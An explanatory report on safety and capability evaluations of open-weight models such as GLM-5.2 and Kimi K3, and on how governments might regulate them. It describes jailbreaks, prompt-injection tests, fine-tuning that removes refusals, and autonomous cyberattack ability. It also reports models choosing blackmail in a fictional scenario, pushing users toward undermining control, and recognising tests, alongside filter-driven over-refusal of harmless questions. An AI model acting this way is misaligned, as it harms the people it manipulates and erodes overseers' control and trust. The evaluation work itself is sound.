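Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* on 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than using an API from Z.ai or another host. It warns that tests of those services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

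CAISI chose to test GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. At 8 bits, the model's 753 billion parameters take up about 753 GB, compared with about 1,506 GB at 16 bits, and fit on one server with eight H200s.

A wrong setting can lower a model's scores and make it look less dangerous than it is. To check for this, CAISI repeated two tests that Z.ai had reported, one of graduate-level science and one of competition mathematics, and reproduced Z.ai's results. This is good evidence that the model was running properly and that 8-bit storage had done little damage, but it is weaker evidence for long tasks, where small errors have more time to build up. CAISI also found that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so an evaluator who didn't know about the prompt would have underrated the model.

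GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading closed models on some tests and much worse on others:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

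Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. PortBench is private, so developers can't have trained on its questions, whereas questions from public tests often end up in training data. But PortBench also requires longer work than a mathematics question, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at longer tasks.

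CAISI found a similar gap with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it also ran on its own cloud GPUs. In DeepSeek's published results, the model matched closed models that were about two months old, but on tests that CAISI (2026) had chosen in advance, it was about eight months behind.

To estimate such lags, CAISI combines many test results into one score. It borrows a method from exam design called item response theory, which gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty:

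probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability))

A program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. By this method, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cybersecurity ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

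### How GLM-5.2's safeguards performed

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of thirty publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved developing working attacks and mentioned no malicious aim. A criminal can therefore avoid many refusals by leaving out the reason for a request.

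GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result therefore shows more about how readily the model answers than about how useful its answers would be to someone with bad intentions.

In the safeguard tests, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on but added no filter to GLM-5.2, because a self-hosted copy would have none. This reflects how people use the models, but some of the difference in results may come from the American filters. Anyone who hosts GLM-5.2 could reduce this difference for their own customers by adding a good filter.

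CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2, when it worked as an agent, by hiding instructions in an email or document it had to read. None of 31 publicly available attacks worked. A program that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American ones. The published weights are the right version to test for this kind of safeguard, because resistance to hijacking protects whoever runs the model and they have no reason to remove it.

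People who want to misuse GLM-5.2 have a reason to remove its refusals. CAISI didn't test any version with the refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The AI safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's cyber or biology tasks. Any filter Z.ai may have had on the API didn't block these tasks, so the result should also apply to the weights. CAISI, by contrast, found that the model refused most malicious requests, but it used different tasks, and its results depended heavily on how it framed a request.

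Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's cyber tasks that it could not finish the benchmark. Such refusals are a reassuring sign about the service's safety, but they prevent evaluators from measuring the model's ability. CAISI therefore had American models' filters switched off when it compared those models' abilities with GLM-5.2's.

### Testing K3 before its weights were out

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model and a few days before it released the weights. They had to use a hosted copy, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup" (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

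They don't explain the problem. They may not have wanted to send private test questions to Moonshot's servers, where the company could have recorded them. UK AISI did not use developers' own services for the other open-weight models it tested, and it planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public.

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. K3 scored 32% on it, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is an attack that lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 for none. GLM-5.2's score was slightly higher than the 21.4% CAISI had reported two weeks earlier, so small differences between reports are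 not very meaningful.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and they estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

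UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test didn't penalize K3 for setting off alarms, so a real company should be harder to attack. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work, and that finding should apply to the weights too. The K3 results that look reassuring are less dependable, because the institutes estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while estimates for other models were based on several tests. The institutes also reported no biology tests.

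The security company Irregular later ran K3 itself on three groups of tests for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on short technical tasks. It was also the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out an attack in several stages. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole challenge. On FrontierCyber, where the model has to find unknown flaws in real products, K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

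K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and worse than the best closed models in both Irregular's self-hosted test and the earlier hosted one. This is some evidence that the hosting arrangement didn't badly distort the earlier results. Both evaluations suggest that K3's main improvement is in continuing long tasks after setbacks. Irregular also notes that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and that closed models first solved some of its challenges in early 2026.

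### The same weights on two hosts

Independent researchers have tested Moonshot's models for more than cyber skills. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, and Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published one, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026). After K3's release, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two services that ran the model.

He reached Moonshot's service through OpenRouter, with K3's reasoning switched on and Moonshot's filter active. The other service belonged to the host Together, which ran the official weights without a filter, and there he switched the reasoning off. His questions covered refusals, honesty and persuasion. He also used fictional scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to do something harmful, such as blackmail someone. The results were very different:

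| What Agarwal measured | Moonshot's service | Together's service |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless questions | 70% | 4% |
| Refusals of unsafe questions | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in the fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Score for honesty under pressure | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users on topics classed as "undermining control" | 7% | 95% |

Moonshot's filter probably caused most of the refusals of harmless questions, because most of those questions got an empty answer. On these figures, K3's own refusals are well judged. Anyone who tested only Moonshot's service would have concluded that the model refuses almost everything.

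The other differences are harder to explain because Agarwal changed the filter, the reasoning setting and the host at the same time. K3 may blackmail more often without a filter, or it may behave worse when it answers without reasoning first. To find out, he would need to run the unfiltered weights with reasoning on and off. The exact sizes of these differences are also doubtful, because the audit is one person's work and the refusal figures in its appendix don't match the main text.

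In the same scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose blackmail 98% of the time, GPT-4o 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. K3's rate depended heavily on the configuration, but in both it fell between those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Even when the weights run without a filter, test results may not reflect ordinary use, because K3 often recognises a test and may behave differently when it does. Agarwal read 100 of its responses himself, and all of them described the scenario as an evaluation. In 42, the response also named the research on which he had based the scenario. Recognition alone can't explain K3's behaviour, though, because on Together's service it nearly always recognised both the blackmail scenario and one involving murder, but acted harmfully only in the blackmail scenario.

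OpenAI cancelled Agarwal's access key for "prohibitive biological use" after he sent its models, which he was using for comparison, questions from a standard biology test. The cancellation doesn't seem to have changed his results, but it shows that a host's monitoring can stop a safety test as well as an attack. Someone who hosts the tested model themselves avoids that risk for that model, though many evaluations also use a closed model to grade the answers.

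### Building the worst version on purpose

None of these evaluators altered the weights to make the model more dangerous. OpenAI had done so with gpt-oss-120b in 2025, before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that earlier tests by developers had a basic flaw, because they measured how often the released version refused, while determined attackers would use an altered one.

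The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expert knowledge, good training software and at least $1 million for GPU time. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained it for biology with a web browser and, separately, for cybersecurity with programming tools. They kept the resulting weights private and only outlined their methods.

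They compared these altered models with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. The biology model did slightly better than o3 on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two performed about equally. The altered cybersecurity model did worse than o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving a beginner meaningful help to create a known threat.

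Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. In the SecureBio tests, the altered model scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The researchers hadn't trained the rival models in the same way, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They concluded that releasing it might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public, and OpenAI released it.

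One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that OpenAI was judging its own product. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the lack of external oversight and calls the standard of comparison "a moving target". If every new model scored three points higher than the best one already published, each developer could truthfully call the increase small, but after ten releases the public would have a model that scored 30 points higher.

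A worst-case test can also go out of date. It measures how dangerous a model became with the methods and tools available at the time. People can still apply better training methods to the published weights later, so a reassuring result in 2025 may not hold in 2027.

### Who can afford a worst-case test of K3?

An outside evaluator could probably afford to remove K3's refusals, since training a small set of added weights only just fits on one server with eight B300s. Removing refusals might change the cyber results little, because GLM-5.2 and K3 rarely refused cyber tasks. It would matter more for biology, where refusals may have hidden some of what the models can do.

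Training K3 to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field would cost far more. At 16 bytes per parameter, full retraining needs about 45 TB of memory, or 560 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $27,000 a day, so $1 million would pay for 37 days. Most independent evaluators can't spend that much on a single model. The developer already has the hardware and skills to run this kind of test, which is the only kind that could reassure everyone but also the hardest for outsiders to repeat. Casper and colleagues also cite the computing cost of such tests as an obstacle to evaluating many models.

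Most developers don't seem to do this work. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing methods, designed mostly for closed models, overlook risks specific to open weights, and they propose a set of approaches suited to those risks, which they call "proportional evaluation". Only one family met all four of their standards, and most met none. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability to gpt-oss in the weeks after its release, without comparable tests.

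Some people see little point in testing the published version, because criminals will use a different version. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes this objection and replies that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. That is true, but a closed model's developer can watch for such attempts and stop them.

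Tests of ability remain useful even when tests of refusals don't. If K3 as published can complete an attack on a simulated network, a version without refusals can too. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in the published version doesn't need to build the worst-case version to know there is a problem, but one who finds nothing needs to test beyond the published version.

### How far open models lag behind on cyber tasks

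Even a modest test of the published weights can give defenders a warning. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how soon open-weight models match the cyber abilities of the best closed ones. The institute gave GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and several closed models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It then compared the open-weight models' release dates with those of closed models that had similar scores.

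On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. In the network attack test, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for cyber tasks, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must be longer than seven months. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and because a model with the necessary hacking skills may still get stuck if it loses track of a long plan.

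The estimate also isn't a forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability that UK AISI had measured, and open-weight developers might take more or less time than estimated to match them. The figures apply only to cybersecurity, and they may make open-weight models look slightly weaker than they are because UK AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from them.

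Price may matter as much as the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, so they may not need the most reliable model.

UK AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time". Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities. The benefit depends on how quickly they act, since a flaw that a company leaves unrepaired for a year will still be there when open-weight models catch up.

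### What a bad result can still change

The timing of a test largely determines what people can do about the result. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights 22 days before CAISI finished assessing the model, so it was too late to ask for a delay. The joint assessment of K3 appeared a few days before Moonshot published the weights, so the company could in principle have delayed publication, as Z.ai later did with GLM-5.3.

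Even after the weights are public, people can respond to a bad evaluation result in ways that reduce the risk. Tse and colleagues estimate a model's risk from where and how people use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The releaser can no longer reduce what the published model can do, but other people can still change the other factors. Hosts can filter the kind of request that caused concern or stop offering the model. Software companies can repair the flaws it is good at exploiting, and customers can avoid using it for work where it proved unreliable.

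Filters should have more effect with K3 than with a model that runs on a laptop. If every K3 host used a filter, it would cover nearly everyone who uses the model, but not a group that rents its own servers.

Hubs can also remove derivatives that break their rules, such as copies trained to be harmful, but they have to find them first, and Casper and colleagues note that large hubs struggle to do this reliably. A test of the original model doesn't show how each altered copy behaves.

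Evaluators can do more good before a model's weights are published, but at that stage they usually depend on the developer for access. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before publication but had to leave out some of their tests. Irregular could run any test it wanted, but only after the weights were public. A developer could avoid this trade-off by giving trusted evaluators the weights a few weeks early.

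## Can governments govern the use of published models?

A government can require testing before publication, at least from developers within its reach. It can also regulate the hubs that distribute the weights, the hosts that sell access, the companies that supply chips and data centres, and the people who use the model. Rules for hosts and data centres have little effect on the use of a model that runs on a laptop, because its users need neither, but most users of K3 need at least one of them.

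### Europe's duties for releasers

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Uploading weights to a public hub counts as placing them on the market, according to guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026, a week after Moonshot published K3.

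Every provider must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but the Act exempts providers of open-source models from writing this documentation.

K3's licence probably rules out the exemption, because large hosts of K3 need an agreement with Moonshot. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open-source if it requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

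The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger that a very capable model could do large-scale harm to health, safety or society. Publishing such a model lets outsiders examine it but doesn't make it less dangerous, and the provider can't withdraw it afterwards. The provider must therefore test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

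The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as risky on other evidence. A common estimate of the training computation is:

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for the much smaller Kimi K2, so K3 is very likely above the threshold. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, for example, the training compute would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

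Someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. For K3, that would mean training on another 10 trillion tokens. A university lab that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens would do a hundred-thousandth of that and take on no provider's duties. If a modifier can't find out how much computation the original training took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk. A company also takes on a provider's duties if it builds a model into a product and sells that product in the EU when the model's releaser has clearly excluded the EU from its market.

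The one-third rule spares thousands of small developers a lot of paperwork, but it measures how much computation a change took, not how dangerous the change was. A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, so someone who removed K3's safeguards and published the result would normally fall far below the threshold.

The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot could comply on its own service and download page, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. The rules therefore have most force before publication, when a developer might test properly to avoid a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. K3's size helps regulators at this stage because few companies can afford to train such a model. However, Moonshot is in Beijing, and the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a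 company with little business in Europe.

### Testing in America and guidance in China

The United States has no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary programme for the government to test advanced models shortly before release. White House officials told companies on 4 August that the programme would exclude Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that American open-weight models are also exempt, but that the government may still review one later if its abilities improve sharply.

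Tech Policy Press criticises the exemption using the example of Meta's Muse Spark models. Version 1.1, which is closed, got into an outside company's systems during a safety test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. The decision to publish would exempt version 1.2 from the programme, even though a faulty model cannot be withdrawn once its weights are published. CAISI could still test it, but only after release, as with GLM-5.2.

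Two proposals in Congress would do more. The draft Great American AI Act, which a Republican and a Democrat put forward in June, covers companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained the most powerful models. These companies would have to publish a safety plan, disclose their risk assessments before each release and let independent auditors check their compliance every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. The draft would also stop states from regulating how developers build models. Both the duties and the ban on state regulation would expire after three years.

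The revenue threshold suits closed models better than open ones. A company that gives away its weights may earn much less than one that sells access to a model of similar ability, so it could publish a very dangerous model and still earn too little for the law to apply.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress in early September, would instead promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, accuses the bill's sponsors of double standards. As both articles describe it, the bill relies on warnings and doesn't ban K3.

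China already checks models before companies offer them to the Chinese public. A developer must submit the model to the Cyberspace Administration and show that it meets the state's content rules, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. These checks cover public services in China, so they do little to protect foreigners who download the weights.

The national AI Safety Governance Framework deals more directly with publication. It comes from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, and is guidance, not law. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, it advises that developers and open-source communities should work together on clearer rules for disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and assigning responsibility for security. A hub could follow this advice by requiring a risk statement on each model's page. But the framework sets no penalty for a releaser who ignores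 the advice, and a risk statement doesn't bind a self-hoster who never reads it.

The Chinese government may also restrict publication. Lawfare reported in July that it was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could stop future releases abroad far more effectively than an American ban, because Moonshot has to obey Chinese law. They wouldn't affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

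### What a hub can take down

Hugging Face can remove a model's page. It also lets releasers "gate" a model, which requires people to log in, share their contact details and sometimes wait for approval before they can download it. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model its creator had trained on hateful forum posts. A law could require hubs like Hugging Face to block downloads of models that fail a safety test, or to record who downloads the most dangerous ones.

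A hub can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can upload them elsewhere. Alibaba's hub, ModelScope, is in China, so an American order might not apply to it. K3's size doesn't prevent copying either, since the whole model downloads in about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

Some people think a ban on an open-weight model would be useless. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. Tech Policy Press replies that laws against guns and stolen credit cards are worth having even though some people break them. It also argues that anyone who wants to use a banned model needs a model hub or a cloud company, and American law can reach the largest of these.

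That reply is much stronger for K3 than for a small model. Someone who gets a banned model from a friend can use it at once if it runs on a laptop, but to use K3 they would still have to find a server. That server could be in a foreign data centre, though, and Tech Policy Press accepts that offshore facilities are the real gap. It suggests closing the gap through cooperation with China.

NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face could change how the hub uses its powers. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that NVIDIA had confirmed the $12.93 billion deal and promised to keep the site open. Hugging Face was already based in New York, so the deal makes little difference to which laws apply. But NVIDIA sells the chips that run K3, so it has a strong reason to keep very large models easy to download. NVIDIA also depends on export licences from the US government, which would give officials a new way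 to put informal pressure on the hub. Anyone whose model was removed because of such pressure would find it harder to challenge the removal than if a law had required it.

### The American dispute over K3

Washington's dispute with Moonshot began over how the company had made K3, not how people might use it. In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This technique, called distillation, is common, but the owners of closed models object when competitors use it without permission. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that Kratsios also claimed Moonshot had built a system to hide the distillation, had obtained servers with restricted NVIDIA chips, and could use more computing power in Thailand.

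Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions or a place on the Entity List for Chinese companies that copy American models. Companies on that list can't receive certain American technology without a licence.

Moonshot AI denies the accusation and says K3's abilities come from changes to the model's design. Anthropic had said in February that it had linked 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, many through fake accounts. If that is right, Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but the exchanges came too early to show that it used Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Just Security, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing.

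Officials considered several responses, including a ban on Chinese models in government systems, a national emergency declaration that would restrict business involving them, and, according to Lawfare, an order making American companies liable for hosting them. A broad ban would affect many businesses. Singh reports that Chinese models have accounted for at least 30% of companies' use of OpenRouter every week since February.

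The US government had not enacted a general ban by 28 July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026), and the measures that followed were narrower. On 19 October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets concerning Google's AI technology, not Anthropic's. A week later China proposed rules for punishing foreign companies that infringe Chinese trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). In November the US government restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad.

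Critics of a ban prefer narrower measures. The Atlantic Council wants the government to regulate conduct rather than code, and warns that a ban could weaken American competition because start-ups and researchers regularly use open models. Just Security suggests that companies that believe their technology was stolen complain to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing products. That might not work for downloaded models, because an American appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's powers over imports cover physical goods and not digital files.

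### A free download or a business deal?

Even if the United States sanctioned Moonshot, it might be unable to stop Americans from using K3. Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block transactions with foreign parties but exempts "information". Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information. A person who downloads K3 pays Moonshot nothing and may have no contact with the company.

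Interconnected, which reports Harrell's view, argues that K3's licence weakens this protection for large hosts because they need an agreement with Moonshot, probably one that shares revenue, which is plainly a business deal. The government could forbid the deal by sanctioning Moonshot, or by using a rarely invoked Commerce Department rule on information and communications technology that lets it block risky transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries.

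The effect of sanctions would therefore depend on how somebody uses the model:

| American user | Deal with Moonshot? | Likely effect of sanctions on Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company selling access to K3 | Yes | The government could forbid the agreement and the payments |
| Customer of Moonshot's own API | Yes | The government could forbid the payments |
| Independent host earning $5 million a year | No | Unclear; the host could argue that it only downloaded information |
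| Company running K3 for internal use | No | Unclear, for the same reason |

The large cloud company would still have the weights, but Moonshot's licence would forbid it to sell access without an agreement that American law now prevented it from signing. Moonshot's own terms would thus help to enforce an American ban. The company might carry on and risk being sued, since it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. An MIT-licensed model such as GLM-5.2 requires no such agreement, so the government would have none to block.

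Hosts without an agreement can't be sure IEEPA doesn't apply to them. The law also covers dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest, as the Harvard Law Review explains, and the government could argue that Moonshot keeps such an interest in K3. American sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. A court would have to decide whether running a downloaded model for paying customers is more like providing a restricted service or using a published book.

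Export controls fit K3 less well because they mainly govern what leaves the country. In June the Commerce Department used them to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds had no precedent, and one of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn it. If the department wins, it will have a stronger case for treating AI models as controlled technology, but K3 would still be an import, and Just Security calls the idea of using export controls against imports "puzzling".

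Governments can also regulate hosts without banning a model. They could require hosts to filter dangerous requests, keep records, report serious misuse and label AI-generated text or images. Tse and colleagues point out that people who host a model themselves can omit or remove such labels, but few people can run K3 themselves, so rules for hosts would cover most of its output. Some customers would move to foreign hosts to avoid the rules, and a government could do little about that unless those hosts wanted customers or payments from its country.

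### Checking who rents the chips

Every host and serious self-hoster of K3 depends on a supplier of chips or data-centre space. The November rule uses this dependence. It requires a licence to supply certain advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The requirement also applies if a centre that already has the chips starts to provide such access.

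The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Earlier figures for K3 show how much this leaves out:

| Job | H100s | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Running K3 on Hyperstack's set-up | 32 | 4% |
| Retraining all the weights of a trillion-parameter model | 256 | 34% |
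| Retraining all of K3's weights | 560 | 74% |

A Chinese company could therefore rent enough H100s abroad to run K3, or even retrain it completely, without triggering the licence requirement. A criminal group based in France could rent as many as it liked, because the rule applies only to companies from restricted countries. The government designed the rule to slow the development of new Chinese models, not to stop people from misusing published ones.

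It may succeed in slowing development. Moonshot fears that the gap between its major releases will grow from six months to a year or more, according to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned to have around three trillion parameters, may slip from November to early 2027 or later. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

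The rule also requires suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to companies from restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers are expected to keep records of the answers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. The checks also cover customers who rent through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

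A government that wanted to deter misuse of K3 could require similar checks on anyone who rents enough GPU memory to run it. This is practical because the model needs a whole server, which costs a lot and leaves a payment record. But many law-abiding companies rent servers of that size, and the supplier can't tell from an invoice which of them are running K3. Requiring suppliers to inspect what customers run would take away much of the privacy that leads people to host models themselves. Identity checks would therefore help mainly with investigations after a crime. They wouldn't affect people who already own the hardware, including the few who run compressed copies at home.

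### Laws for users

Ordinary criminal law applies to users. Breaking into a computer system is a crime whichever model the intruder uses, so prosecutors do not need a special law about open weights. Finding the person responsible is harder. If a criminal used K3 through a host, the police can ask for the host's records. Criminals who ran it themselves control their own records, though whoever rented or sold them the server may have a record of the order.

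A government can more easily control its own staff's use of models. It could bar Chinese models from official computers and check that departments comply, as some American officials proposed in July. This would protect official data from a model with a hidden fault but have no effect on private misuse. The model's size makes little difference, because a department's technicians can inspect its computers either way.

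### What should be compulsory?

The companies that signed the July letter want governments to avoid early restrictions on open-weight models. Lawfare later counted over 230 signatories besides NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta. The signatories argue that open models increase competition and spread the benefits of AI more widely. PPC Land reports that they also ask governments to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and deal with illegal copying through targeted laws.

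Anthropic didn't sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated one. He thinks a ban on business use would restrict legitimate American companies and is unlikely to affect the terrorists and hostile governments he worries about. He recommends instead that governments keep powerful chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

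Amodei argues for compulsory tests mainly because attack may be much easier than defence in biology. A capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. If so, the letter's claim that open models help defenders would be wrong for biology, even if it were right for cybersecurity. He wants such questions settled case by case through testing.

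Just Security supports mandatory testing but objects to Amodei's proposal on distillation. It warns that the government could use unproven accusations to shut out Chinese models, most of which compete with Anthropic's. Amodei's proposed chip controls would also hold back those competitors, though he defends the controls on national security grounds.

The White House opposes compulsory testing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would stifle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. This objection is fair against a law that lists particular tests, but weaker against one that lets an expert body such as CAISI choose them. Another objection is that strict rules for American releases alone could backfire. An article in Just Security argues that ending open-weight development in the United States would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

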